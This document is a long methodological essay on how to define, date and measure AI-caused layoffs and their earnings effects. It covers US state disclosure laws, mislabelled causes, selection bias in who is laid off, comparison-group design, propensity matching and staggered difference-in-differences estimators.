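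The delivery company UPS gave differing accounts of AI's role in its layoffs in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Carol Tomé, described new technologies, including AI, as part of what made the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. A spokesperson later denied that AI was replacing workers. At Amazon, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in a memo that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that Amazon was also among the employers that filed New York notices without ticking the automation box. The memo and the filings may be consistent, since the memo was about the future and those layoffs may have had other causes.

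Legal risk can also make employers more or less candid about AI's role in layoffs. US companies can be liable for misleading investors, so a statement in an annual report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. Oracle's latest annual report, which Tech.co quotes, attributes reductions in its workforce to its use of AI. But a bill in New York, the proposed automation displacement protection act, would give workers who lose jobs to technology a 90-day transition with continued employment or pay, or a retraining program, according to National Law Review. If it passed, employers would have a new financial reason to describe a layoff as ordinary cost-cutting.

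### New disclosure laws

Several governments are trying to collect better information on AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 and, according to Giella, requires employers to state in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change played a part. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on September 30, and it takes effect in July 2027. It applies to layoffs that AI or other automated technology causes "in whole or in substantial part", according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Employers will have to list the job functions they are automating, and the state will publish quarterly summaries.

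The list of job functions could be more useful to researchers than another checkbox, because they could compare it with the duties of the people who left and with the employer's later job adverts. But SB 951 does not change which layoffs require a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small layoffs will still go unrecorded. An earlier draft would also have made employers report when they stopped hiring because of AI. The final law omits this, so it will not help researchers count people who are never hired.

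New York's AI Labor Information Act would help with this by requiring publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers they displaced because of AI, how many jobs they created and how many positions they chose not to refill (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). State Senator George Borrello objected to the bill, asking whether it would count if he used ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Researchers who want to use the reports will need to know whether they include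 such cases.

Congress also has a bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

These measures set different thresholds for AI's role. An employer might cut 100 jobs, 80 because of falling sales and 20 because of new AI software. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January and referred to committee, would require the employer to report that AI was a cause "in whole or in part" and to estimate the share of positions affected. In California, the employer could reasonably decide that a fifth is not a "substantial part" and report nothing. Researchers should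 not add the two states' figures together, or assume that a jump in reported AI layoffs in July 2027 reflects an actual increase.

### When AI does the work and when it only gets the money

Employers can honestly say they cut jobs "because of AI" and mean different things. Suppose the insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with software, while a cloud computing company lays off 200 facilities managers to help pay for data centres. Without AI, all 400 people would still have their jobs, so all 400 layoffs count as caused by AI. But the software does only the claims handlers' work, so only they may find that other employers no longer need their skills. The facilities managers are in much the same position as people laid off in any other round of cost-cutting.

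A study of whether AI layoffs reduce workers' earnings more than other layoffs should therefore keep the two groups apart. If the handlers lose 10 percentage points more of their earnings than workers in ordinary layoffs, and the facilities managers lose no more than usual, pooling equal numbers of each gives a difference of 5 points. That average is correct for layoffs involving AI, but it understates the extra loss for people whose work AI can do by half. Oracle may have both kinds of layoff, since it uses AI in its own operations and also sells computing power to AI companies.

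Some employers may also lay people off because they expect AI to do the work later. These expectations are often wrong. In a 2025 survey of businesses in the New York region, 13 percent of service firms using AI expected it to influence layoffs in the next six months, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*. About as many had expected this a year earlier, but only 1 percent reported AI layoffs in the six months before the 2025 survey, though the two periods do not quite match.

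A researcher can tell these cases apart by checking which tasks the software took over, whether it was running before people left, and whether the employer soon hired for the same job again. A company that lays off 50 translators and advertises for 40 a year later probably overestimated its software. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), a plan that does not specify which work AI will change "looks a lot like plain cost cutting".

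### Asking the workers

Displaced workers sometimes know things about a layoff that their employers don't disclose. A claims handler who spent the last few months correcting the software's decisions has good reason to blame it. But a worker whose employer lost customers to a rival with better AI may not know that AI was involved, and one who reads about AI layoffs every week may blame AI for an ordinary budget cut. Surveys that ask displaced workers whether they blame AI therefore miss some layoffs that AI caused and include some that it didn't.

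To account for leavers who wrongly blame AI, a researcher could compare the reasons people give for leaving firms that adopted AI and similar firms that did not, much as Flaaen and colleagues compared leavers' reasons at shrinking and stable firms. If 12 percent of leavers blame AI at the adopters and 4 percent do at the others, the 8-percentage-point difference is a better guide to AI's effect than the 12 percent. But the difference is only a total, so the researcher still could not tell which of the 12 percent are right.

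### Dating adoption instead of layoffs

Researchers estimating AI's effect on everyone at a firm need to know when the firm adopted AI, but not why each worker left. Surveys date adoption only roughly. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that more than 60 percent of service firms in its region used AI, up from 40 percent in 2025. An annual survey can narrow a new adopter's start date to a twelve-month window, but only if it follows the same firms. Many adopters have also changed very little so far. The New York Fed reports that a small share of workers at a typical firm accounts for most of the use, and that spending on AI is generally modest.

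Modest spending also makes adoption hard to find in company accounts. Economists have dated earlier automation at Dutch firms by spikes in their spending, but a few hundred chatbot subscriptions may not produce a visible spike. A job advert for someone to integrate AI is a clearer sign that a firm plans something substantial, though the firm may never fill the post, and firms that buy finished products may not need to hire anyone. The rollout of a specific tool usually gives the most precise date, especially if the employer's usage logs record who used it. Even then, staff may have been using chatbots without permission for months before the rollout, which the trade publication Human Resources Director calls "shadow AI".

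Recording the wrong start date can hide a real effect. Suppose the software permanently lowers pay by 5 percent from the day people start using it, but the researcher records that day a year late. If the researcher compares later pay with pay in the year before the recorded date, both periods include the 5 percent loss and the estimated effect is zero. If the researcher instead uses pay from three years before the recorded date, the estimate is a 5 percent loss. A baseline that ends before the earliest plausible start date is therefore safer, which for the insurer means before March 2025.

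### How wrong labels shrink the estimate

Wrong labels do similar damage to studies that compare AI layoffs with other layoffs. Suppose that layoffs in which AI takes over the work cost people 10 percentage points more of their earnings than other layoffs do. A researcher cannot observe the true cause and has to rely on a flag, such as the employer's statement. AI is the true cause of 60 percent of the flagged layoffs and 10 percent of the unflagged ones. If an ordinary layoff costs $L$ points, the average losses are

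$$\text{flagged: } L + 0.6 \times 10 = L + 6 \qquad \text{unflagged: } L + 0.1 \times 10 = L + 1$$

and the measured gap is $(0.6 - 0.1) \times 10 = 5$ points, half the true one. More generally, if the true shares are $p_1$ and $p_0$ and the true difference is $\Delta$, the measured gap is $(p_1 - p_0)\Delta$. A larger sample makes the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

The number of layoffs that employers flag as caused by AI can be right even when a comparison of those layoffs with others is badly wrong. If employers flag 200 of 1,000 layoffs, but AI caused 120 of those and 80 of the other 800, the flagged total matches the true total even though 80 flagged layoffs had other causes. The error does less harm to a study that compares flagged workers with people who kept their jobs. If the true loss is 30 points from an AI layoff and 20 points from any other layoff, that study finds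 a loss of 26 points from an AI layoff.

The calculation assumes that workers whose layoffs have the same true cause lose the same amount on average, whether or not the employer blames AI. This could easily be false, because flagged and unflagged workers may differ in other ways that affect earnings. If the employers that blame AI are mostly technology firms, and a weak market for technology workers adds 4 points to every flagged worker's loss, the measured gap is 9 points. If flagged workers instead have better contacts and lose 4 points less, the gap is 1 point.

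If the assumption holds, a researcher can correct the estimate by auditing a sample of layoffs. Suppose investigators check company records and interview managers and workers for 100 flagged and 100 unflagged layoffs, and find that AI was the true cause of 60 of the flagged layoffs and 10 of the unflagged ones. Dividing the measured gap of 5 points by the difference between those shares, 0.5, gives the correct gap of 10 points. But samples this small estimate the shares imprecisely, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 13, even if the measured gap is exact. If the assumption fails, the correction magnifies the error, turning the gaps of 9 and 1 into 18 and 2.

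### Reporting several definitions

No single definition is reliable enough, so a study should report its results under several. A strict definition might require both that the employer cite AI as a reason for the layoff and that records show software took over the work. A broader one could accept either the employer's or the worker's statement that AI was a reason. The broadest could include every layoff from an AI-exposed job, which is roughly how Goldman Sachs classified displaced workers in the research that Lichtenberg describes. Goldman's method does not depend on anyone's explanation, but it would also count a claims handler whose employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons.

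It also helps to compare each group with layoffs that show no sign of AI at all, and to leave the doubtful cases out. With invented but plausible shares, and the same true difference of 10 points, the results might look like this:

| Definition | True AI layoffs in the group | True AI layoffs in the comparison group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer names AI and records confirm it | 90% | 5% | 8.5 points |
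| Employer or worker names AI | 60% | 5% | 5.5 points |
| Any layoff from an AI-exposed job | 25% | 5% | 2 points |

If AI layoffs reduce workers' earnings more than other layoffs do, the difference should grow as the definition of an AI layoff gets stricter. A difference that stays the same or shrinks suggests another cause, such as the industries the flagged workers come from. However, the strictest definition will usually cover few workers, and employers with good enough records to confirm AI's role may not be typical. Researchers should therefore publish the number of workers under each definition along with the estimate, and choose the definitions and dates before looking at any earnings data.

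## Building a comparison group when layoffs are not random

A complete and accurate list of AI layoffs would not be enough to estimate how much workers lost from them, because the workers on the list differ from other workers. The insurer that buys claims software may have been losing customers before the purchase. Its managers chose which claims handlers to lay off. Some handlers may have seen the advert for an AI engineer in March 2025 and found other jobs well before the layoffs of August 2026. Each of these kinds of selection can bias the estimated loss, and the biases do not all run in the same direction.

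### Which firms shed workers

A firm that cuts staff has usually been doing worse than other firms, and its workers would probably have had small raises even without the cuts. Comparing them with workers at healthy firms therefore makes the earnings loss from a layoff look too large. Layoffs caused by AI may produce the opposite bias. If the firms that replace people with software are mostly growing fast, their workers would have had good raises had they stayed, and comparing them with workers at average firms makes the loss look too small.

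A researcher can see which way the bias runs by comparing headcount, sales and average pay at the two sets of firms over about five years before the event. The usual remedy is to choose comparison workers at firms that had been growing or shrinking at a similar rate. Flaaen and colleagues instead chose them at firms whose employment had changed by no more than 5 percent, to exclude employers that were booming or in crisis. In their data, using everyone who kept a job as the comparison group gave much the same result.

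Some apparent layoffs are only changes in an employer's identification number, often after a merger or reorganisation. Birinci, Park and See (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, linked Canadian tax records to the forms on which employers must state why a worker left. After they applied the usual 30 percent rule and a standard merger filter to the years 2008 to 2010, 44 percent of the apparent mass-layoff separations still had no such form. On average, these workers had moved to the same new employer as more than half of their old employer's staff, so most of them had probably changed employers only on paper. Counting them as displaced biases the estimated loss towards zero. They recommend a stricter filter, which drops an event if half of the old workforce moves to one employer or half of the new employer's workforce comes from one previous employer.

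Researchers studying AI should look at such events before dropping them. If the insurer transfers its claims desk to an outsourcing company, which replaces the handlers with software a year later, the filter removes the transfer that began their displacement.

### Which workers they choose

Managers who cut part of a workforce tend to keep the people they value most. In the Canadian data, laid-off workers were 5 to 16 percentage points more likely than colleagues who stayed to have been in the lowest-paid fifth of the firm. Low pay alone does not bias a difference-in-differences estimate, but the estimate will overstate the earnings loss if these workers' pay would have grown more slowly even without the layoff. Checking where laid-off workers stood in the firm's pay ranking can help detect this selection, but it can miss selection based on things managers know about their staff that are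 not in pay records.

*Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) models how other employers guess a worker's ability when only the current employer knows it. Suppose ten claims handlers each earn $50,000. Five are worth $60,000 a year to any insurer and five $40,000, but only their current employer knows which. If the office closes, other insurers know nothing about any individual and offer all ten $50,000. If the employer lays off five, other insurers guess that these are the weaker ones and offer them $40,000. All ten earned the same beforehand, but only those selected for layoff take a pay cut.

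To test this, the economists used the 1984 and 1986 US displaced worker surveys to study men who had found new jobs. White-collar men lost about 5.5 percentage points more of their weekly earnings after a layoff than after a plant closure, although the two groups had earned about the same before. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the difference is only just distinguishable from zero. The pattern across types of worker is more persuasive. The difference was 8.7 points for white-collar men with at least two years in the job. There was no clear difference for white-collar men with less tenure, whom the employer had had little time to judge, or for blue-collar men, whose layoffs often followed seniority rules.

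The finding that workers lose more after layoffs than after closures may not apply to everyone. Hu and Taber (2005), in *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender*, found this pattern only for white men. The other groups they studied lost more after closures.

Gibbons and Katz found the largest effect among experienced office workers, whose work current AI can often do. Matching on past earnings would not remove the effect, because the laid-off men's past earnings looked normal. Whether to remove it depends on the research question, since any lower offers the laid-off handlers get from other insurers are part of what the layoff cost them. But a comparison of AI layoffs with other layoffs will be misleading if employers draw different conclusions about the workers in each group. Employers may think better of a handler whose whole team was replaced by software than of one laid off for ordinary reasons,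 but they may think worse of a handler whose insurer kept the colleagues who worked well with the software.

The best remedy is to study layoffs in which managers don't choose who loses their job. Cederlöf (2025), in *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss*, used Sweden's last-in-first-out rule, which makes the risk of layoff jump at a particular length of service. Workers just above and just below that point should have similar ability. An AI study could get similar protection where an employer abolishes an entire team, provided the researcher uses the team's membership from well before the announcement, since managers may have moved their favourites to other teams by the time it is made.

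What a layoff signals about a worker's ability is probably not the main reason layoffs reduce earnings. If it were, people who lose their jobs in small layoffs should do worst, since managers can be most selective when they cut only a few workers. Flaaen and colleagues found some support for this. Workers who attributed their job loss to the firm's distress fared better if the firm was shrinking fast than if it was stable. In Canada, however, laid-off workers' earnings were 54 percent below their expected level a year after a mass layoff and about 36 percent below it after other layoffs. Cederlöf found lasting losses only in mass layoffs. A large layoff puts many similar people on the job market at once, which seems to have outweighed the weaker signal in both studies.

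### Closures or mass layoffs

Many economists prefer to study closures rather than mass layoffs because managers don't choose which workers to lay off when a whole workplace closes. But closures are rarer and less typical. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2024) identifies 21,000 closures in Sweden between 1997 and 2014. These displaced about 180,000 workers with at least three years of tenure, fewer than nine per closure. The workers came disproportionately from manufacturing and small workplaces, and few had worked in schools, hospitals or public administration.

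AI rarely closes a workplace. An insurer that automates claims still needs people for disputed ones, and its sales and legal departments carry on as before. Without a closure, the researcher has to account for how managers chose whom to lay off and decide which departures the automation caused, which is rarely in doubt when everybody leaves. Some AI events do eliminate a whole team or site. A call centre, for example, may shut because its main client has switched to a chatbot. Even a few dozen such cases are worth collecting as a check on the rest. If workers from abolished teams and closed sites lose about as much as workers from partial layoffs, selection by managers is probably not distorting the results much.

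Older evidence suggests that the distortion is moderate. When Birinci and colleagues restricted their sample to closures, laid-off workers' losses were only slightly smaller. Together with the 5.5 points in Gibbons and Katz, this result suggests an error of a few percentage points rather than tens. Nobody knows whether managers are choosier when deciding who will work alongside AI.

### Who leaves before the event

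Workers often hear about a closure or an AI project early, and those who leave in response are not a random sample. *Labor turnover before plant closure* (Schwerdt, 2011) found that people who left closing Austrian plants in the last two quarters before closure had significantly smaller losses than those who stayed to the end. The early leavers had also earned more beforehand, according to an earlier version, *Labor Turnover before Plant Closure* (2008). A study that counts only the people present on the last day will therefore overstate the average loss. Suppose an office has 100 employees, of whom 30 leave early and lose 5 percent of their earnings, while the other 70 lose 25 percent. The average loss is 19 percent across all 100 employees, but 25 percent among those who stayed.

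Omitting early quits makes the earnings loss look too large, but omitting early layoffs has the opposite effect. In the Canadian mass layoffs, 53 percent of quits and 27 percent of layoffs came before the month in which layoffs peaked. People laid off nine to twelve months before the peak lost about 60 percent of their earnings in the following year, compared with 54 percent for those laid off in the peak month. The early group had also been paid less before the layoff.

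Birinci and colleagues found no sign that the best workers left first. People who quit early had earned slightly less than people who quit late. They warn that quits make up a larger share of early departures and layoffs a larger share of later ones, so a researcher who cannot distinguish quits from layoffs may wrongly conclude that high earners leave first. This problem may explain some of the Austrian result.

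A researcher can detect selective leaving by plotting how many people leave each month and what they used to earn, and comparing this with similar firms that have no event. To correct for it, the researcher can draw up the list of workers before the two sets of firms start to diverge and follow everyone on it. Schwerdt concluded that two quarters was far enough back for Austrian closures. Two quarters would be much too short for the insurer, where seventeen months passed between the advert and the layoffs.

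### Whether quits count

A list fixed that early includes people who later quit, and economists disagree about whether to treat them as displaced. Flaaen and colleagues, who compared leavers' reasons at shrinking and stable firms, matched a survey answer to a payroll job only if that job ended within a quarter of the date the worker gave and paid almost nothing for the next year. Their method also gives, for each reason, the share of departures that the contraction caused:

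$$\text{share caused} = \frac{\text{leaving rate at shrinking firms} - \text{leaving rate at stable firms}}{\text{leaving rate at shrinking firms}}$$

| Reason the worker gave | Leaving each quarter, shrinking firms | Leaving each quarter, stable firms | Share caused by the contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff, bankruptcy, sale of the business or slack work | 5.5% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Quit to take another job | 2.1% | 0.7% | 67% |
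| Anything else | 2.6% | 0.6% | 77% |

This calculation implies that two-thirds of the people who quit shrinking firms would have stayed if their firm had been stable. It assumes that the shrinking firms would otherwise have had the same quit rate as the stable ones.

We can use the same logic to separate the earnings gains of the two kinds of quitters. Suppose people who quit stable firms gain 9 percent on average and people who quit shrinking firms gain 3 percent. If a third of the quitters at shrinking firms would have left anyway and gained 9 percent on average, the other two-thirds must have gained nothing on average, because $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 = 3$.

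Birinci and colleagues had employers' recorded reasons for each departure. A year after leaving, workers recorded as laid off earned 54 percent less than expected, and those recorded as quitting earned 22 percent less. A standard study of the same events would have reported a 28 percent loss, because it could not have separated layoffs from quits and would also have included the false separations. After six years, the losses were about 20 percent for layoffs and 5 percent for quits. The 54 percent figure partly reflects people with very low earnings, who count heavily because the study averages the logarithm of earnings. Excluding them would reduce the 54 percent loss to roughly 44 percent.

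A small loss is weak evidence about what caused someone to leave a job. The economists conclude from the gap between quitters and laid-off workers that quits during mass layoffs are not really involuntary, since otherwise quitters would fare about as badly as laid-off workers. This doesn't follow, because a claims handler who hears about the software, finds another job in time and resigns has left because of AI, yet loses less than a colleague who found nothing. Estimates of the average loss from an AI event should include the quits it caused, while estimates of the loss from being laid off should exclude them. A study with good enough records can report both.

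Results for quitters also differ between the two studies. Quitters earned slightly more than the comparison group in the US data but much less in the Canadian data. Both results could be right, because the US figure covers only people who quit to take another job, while the Canadian figure covers quits of every kind during a recession.

Recorded reasons for leaving a job are more trustworthy in some countries than in others. In the United States, an employer's insurance contributions rise when former staff claim unemployment benefits, which gives it a reason to record a layoff as a quit. Canadian employers have little to gain from doing this because their contributions do not rise.

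### Comparison workers who never lose a job

The Pennsylvania study compared displaced workers with people who stayed with one employer throughout, and most later studies have used a similar rule. Pawel Krolikowski's *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* explains why this makes losses look larger. If 15 percent of workers lost their jobs at random each year, earned nothing that year and returned to full pay the next, job loss would have no lasting effect. But ten years after losing a job, 15 percent of displaced workers would be out of work again by chance, while nobody in a comparison group of never-displaced workers would be, so the study would report a permanent loss of 15 percent.

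Krolikowski applied both rules to a US survey that followed households from 1968 to 2009. Under either rule, earnings fell by around 30 percent at first. Ten years later, the estimated loss was about 25 percent when the comparison group included only workers who had never lost a job, but under 5 percent when it included everyone who kept their job in the year of the layoff.

The smaller figure is probably too small. People who lose one job are more likely to lose the next: their risk was above 10 percent a year at first, compared with an average of 4.5 percent. If the first job loss caused this extra risk, its cost should include the effects of later job losses, which the looser method treats as separate events. Assuming that it caused all the extra risk, Krolikowski put the ten-year loss at around 9 percent. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the two rules is statistically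 significant at most of the longer horizons but not in the last two years. The survey also counts some people who were fired and has no long-tenure requirement.

The Swedish closure study supports a figure in this range. Athey and colleagues placed no conditions on what comparison workers did later, and found losses of 24 percent in the year after a closure and 8 percent after ten years.

The choice of rule matters even more for AI. Suppose AI eliminates half of all claims-handling jobs between 2026 and 2030. Handlers who keep their jobs throughout are the lucky or talented ones, and comparing them with people laid off in 2026 attributes to that one layoff the effects of a risk that every handler faced. Under the looser rule, the comparison group includes handlers who lose their jobs in 2028. That is the right comparison for measuring the effect of losing the job in 2026 rather than staying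 and risking a later layoff. But the estimated loss will shrink as AI spreads, because the comparison workers are doing worse, and readers could mistake that for a recovery among the workers laid off in 2026.

### Matching step by step

After making these choices, the researcher can build the comparison group. Athey and colleagues provide a good model, and most of the steps below adapt their approach to the insurer.

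1. **Fix the reference date.** For the insurer it might be the end of 2024, shortly before the advert for an AI engineer. The researcher measures every characteristic used for matching at or before this date, because anything later could be a result of the AI project.
2. **Restrict tenure and age.** The same limits must apply to both groups. The Swedish study required three years with the employer and an age of 24 to 60.
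3. **Remove false events.** The Swedish study dropped closures in which at least 30 percent of the staff moved together to one new workplace or to other sites of the same firm.
4. **List the eligible comparison workers.** They work for employers with no AI event in the same period. The researcher does not require them to keep their jobs afterwards.
5. **Match.** Occupation, industry and region should agree exactly where numbers allow. Earnings in each of several earlier years, firm size, firm growth, age and education need only be close. With this many characteristics, researchers usually estimate each worker's probability of displacement, known as a *propensity score*, and pair people with similar scores. The Swedish study matched three comparison workers to each displaced one.
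6. **Drop people with no counterpart.** If every firm that employs a certain kind of specialist has adopted AI, there is nobody to compare those specialists with. The study should report how many people it lost this way, since they may be the ones AI affects most.
7. **Check balance.** For each characteristic, the researcher divides the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. If displaced workers had earned $60,000, comparison workers $61,000 and the standard deviation is $20,000, the result is 0.05. A common rule of thumb is to accept values below 0.1.

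Researchers should do all of this before looking at earnings after the layoff. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep adjusting the match until the result looks right.

Matching on a single year's earnings can bias the estimated loss. If displaced handlers typically earned $60,000 and other office workers $50,000, the office workers who match will include many who had an unusually good year. Their pay will fall back afterwards, which makes the handlers' loss look smaller than it is. Matching on several years of earnings reduces this problem.

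Good balance is also weaker evidence of a valid comparison than it seems. Flaaen and colleagues started with displaced and comparison workers who differed in age, education, sex, pay and industry, then reweighted the comparison group until the two groups looked alike. The estimated loss barely changed, because the event-study equation already adjusted for age and for each person's permanent level of pay. Unrecorded differences between the groups are a greater threat to the estimate, and a balance table cannot rule them out.

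### What else happened to these employers

The years in which generative AI spread were unusual in other ways, and several of the changes hit the same firms and occupations.

Layoffs that follow pandemic over-hiring can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose a software company grew from 1,000 employees in 2019 to 1,600 in 2022, bought AI tools in 2025 and then cut its staff to 1,200. A comparison with a company that had 1,200 employees all along would attribute the whole cut to AI. But if a company that grew just as fast and did not adopt AI also shrank to 1,250, AI can account for very little of the cut. Researchers should match companies on growth between 2019 and 2022 as well as on size. Requiring six years of tenure at the end of 2024, rather than three, also helps because it excludes people hired in 2021.

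The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Higher rates hurt firms that depend on outside money, such as start-ups that are not yet profitable. Many of these firms were also quick to adopt AI, so layoffs caused by higher rates can be mistaken for layoffs caused by AI. Matching on industry is too coarse to solve this problem when firms in the same industry differ in how much they depend on outside money. Matching on debt and profitability before 2022 works better.

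To separate the effects of remote work from those of AI, a researcher can match workers on whether their jobs were remote before the AI event, then check whether the estimated loss is similar among people who worked on site.

An insurer whose claims handlers work from home in Ohio can offshore their jobs to Manila. If it lays off 200 handlers while advertising for 150 abroad, software did not take over most of the work. But AI may have made the move possible, for instance by translating documents or checking the new staff's decisions. In that case the layoffs are partly an effect of AI, and adjusting for offshoring would remove some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

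### A triple comparison

Matching will not catch everything. A further safeguard is to use people displaced for other reasons, who have been through some of the same selection. The researcher matches stayers to the workers displaced in AI events, matches a separate group of stayers to the workers displaced for other reasons, and compares the two estimated losses. With invented figures for average annual earnings, the results might be:

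| | Before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced in AI events | $60,000 | $48,000 | −20% |
| Their matched stayers | $60,000 | $63,000 | +5% |
| Displaced for other reasons | $50,000 | $45,000 | −10% |
| Their matched stayers | $50,000 | $55,000 | +10% |

The estimated loss is 25 percentage points for AI events and 20 points for other events, so the extra loss from AI events is 5 points. Comparing the two displaced groups directly would have given a difference of 10 points, but half of that comes from slower pay growth in the kinds of jobs the AI group had held, even for people who kept them.

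The estimated effect depends on whether losses are measured in dollars or percentages. The AI group lost $15,000 and the comparison group lost $10,000, a difference of $5,000. But the comparison group's 20 percent loss would have cost the better-paid AI group $12,000, which leaves a difference of only $3,000. The researcher has to decide in advance whether the two groups' earnings would otherwise have moved in parallel in dollars or in percentages.

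If $\tau$ is the true effect of each kind of displacement and $b$ is whatever bias remains after matching, the triple comparison estimates

$$(\tau_{\text{AI}} - \tau_{\text{other}}) + (b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{other}})$$

Comparing pay losses from AI layoffs with those from other displacements gives the right difference if both estimates are equally biased. If managers in both kinds of layoff picked people whose pay would have grown 3 points more slowly than the stayers' pay anyway, both estimated losses are 3 points too large and the difference is still right. But if the other displacements were mostly closures, where managers had no choice about whom to lay off, only the AI estimate is too large, and an estimated difference of 5 points is really 2. Partial layoffs in the same industries and months are therefore a better comparison group for AI layoffs than closures are, even though closures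 give a better estimate of how much pay people lose when they lose a job.

Comparing the two kinds of employer removes the over-hiring problem only if both had over-hired to the same extent. It does not remove the problem if technology firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway while retailers making similar cuts blame weak sales.

The design also assumes that AI has not changed the stayers' pay. In the example, stayers in the AI group's occupations got raises of 5 percent, while the other stayers got 10 percent. If AI caused that gap, the AI group lost 30 points relative to a world without AI, and the true difference between the two groups' losses is 10 points.

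Finally, each subtraction adds noise. If both estimated losses have a standard error of 2 points and are independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 5-point difference then runs from about −0.5 to 10.5, even though each loss is clearly different from zero.

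## Estimating effects when employers adopt AI at different times

Matching handles one event at a time, but a study of AI adoption may cover hundreds of employers that start in different years. For decades, economists pooled such events in a single regression with one effect per worker, one effect per period and one coefficient for adoption:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

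Here $D_{it}$ equals 1 from the date worker $i$'s employer adopts AI, and the other symbols mean the same as in the Pennsylvania equation. Economists call this a *two-way fixed effects* regression. When employers adopt AI at different times, the estimated effect on earnings can be positive even if AI lowered earnings at every employer in the data.

### How earlier adopters distort the estimate

Suppose firms A and B are the same size and their incumbents' earnings would have stayed at 100 without AI. Firm A adopts AI in year 2 and firm B in year 3.

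| Average earnings | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Firm B | 100 | 100 | 98 |

AI lowers outcomes for employer A's workers by 2 points in year 2 and 6 points in year 3, and for employer B's workers by 2 points in year 3. The average of these three effects is −3.3 points.

Between years 1 and 2, the regression compares A with B, which has not adopted yet, and correctly finds an effect of −2. Between years 2 and 3, B adopts and A's status does not change, so the regression uses A as B's comparison group. B's earnings fall by 2 and A's fall by 4, which gives

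$$-2 - (-4) = +2$$

B's workers appear to gain from AI only because A's workers are losing ground faster.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the coefficient is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. If $\bar D$ is the share of years that a firm spends with AI, the weights for A and B are

$$\hat\beta = \mu(-2) + (1-\mu)(+2), \qquad \mu = \frac{1-\bar D_A}{1-(\bar D_A-\bar D_B)} = \frac{1-\tfrac23}{1-\tfrac13} = \frac12$$

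and the regression estimates an effect of exactly zero. Written in terms of the true effects, the same estimate is $1\times(-2) - \tfrac12\times(-6) + \tfrac12\times(-2)$. The effect on A's workers in year 3 has a negative weight, so the more they lose, the better AI looks. If they had lost 10 points instead of 6, the regression would show a gain of 2.

This error would disappear if AI's effect were immediate and constant, because A's earnings would then be flat between years 2 and 3. That is unlikely, since employers reorganise slowly and the software keeps improving.

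Including firms that never adopt AI reduces the error but does not remove it. If we add a third firm of the same size, C, whose earnings stay at 100, the regression gives −2, which has the right sign but is 40 percent too small. Goodman-Bacon found a similar understatement when he re-examined a study of US divorce reforms and female suicide. The regression estimate was about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5.

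The weights also depend on when the data end, because firms that adopt near the middle of the period get the most weight. Adding another year of records can therefore change the estimate even if the effect at every firm stays the same.

### Comparing only with employers that have not adopted yet

The remedy is to choose the comparisons explicitly and never use an employer that has already adopted. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each adoption year $g$ and each later year $t$. Without adjustment for workers' characteristics, it is

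$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G > t]$$

*ATT* stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and $G$ is the year in which a worker's employer adopts AI. The first term is the change in earnings at employers that adopt in year $g$, from the year before adoption to year $t$. The second is the change over the same years at *not-yet-adopters*, employers that have not adopted by year $t$, including any that never do.

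1. Give each worker the adoption year of the employer they had on the reference date, and keep it if they leave. Someone who moves from A to B still belongs to A's group.
2. Calculate $ATT(g,t)$ for every adoption year and every later year that still has a comparison group.
3. If the groups differ in age, occupation or past pay, give more weight to comparison workers who resemble the adopters' workers.
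4. Average the results by years since adoption, by adoption year or by calendar year, depending on the question.
5. Resample whole employers many times to obtain a confidence band for the full path of effects.

With firm C in the data, this procedure recovers the true effects of −2 and −6 for A and −2 for B. Without C, the two-way regression still produced an estimate, but this procedure gives only A's effect in year 2 because no firm without AI is left for comparison in year 3.

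The method assumes that adoption is permanent. An employer that cancels its chatbot after six months violates this assumption. The simplest solution is to keep counting that employer as an adopter and interpret the result as the effect of having started to use AI.

Sun and Abraham (2021) found a related problem in event studies. When effects differ between early and late adopters, the coefficient for one year relative to adoption can include effects from other years. This can also happen to coefficients for the years before adoption, so they may show a false trend or hide a real one. Sun and Abraham instead estimate separate event-study coefficients for each adoption year, using employers that never adopt as the comparison group. If every employer eventually adopts, they use the last to adopt, with only the years before that group starts. They then average the coefficients for each year relative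 to adoption, weighting each adoption year by its share of workers.

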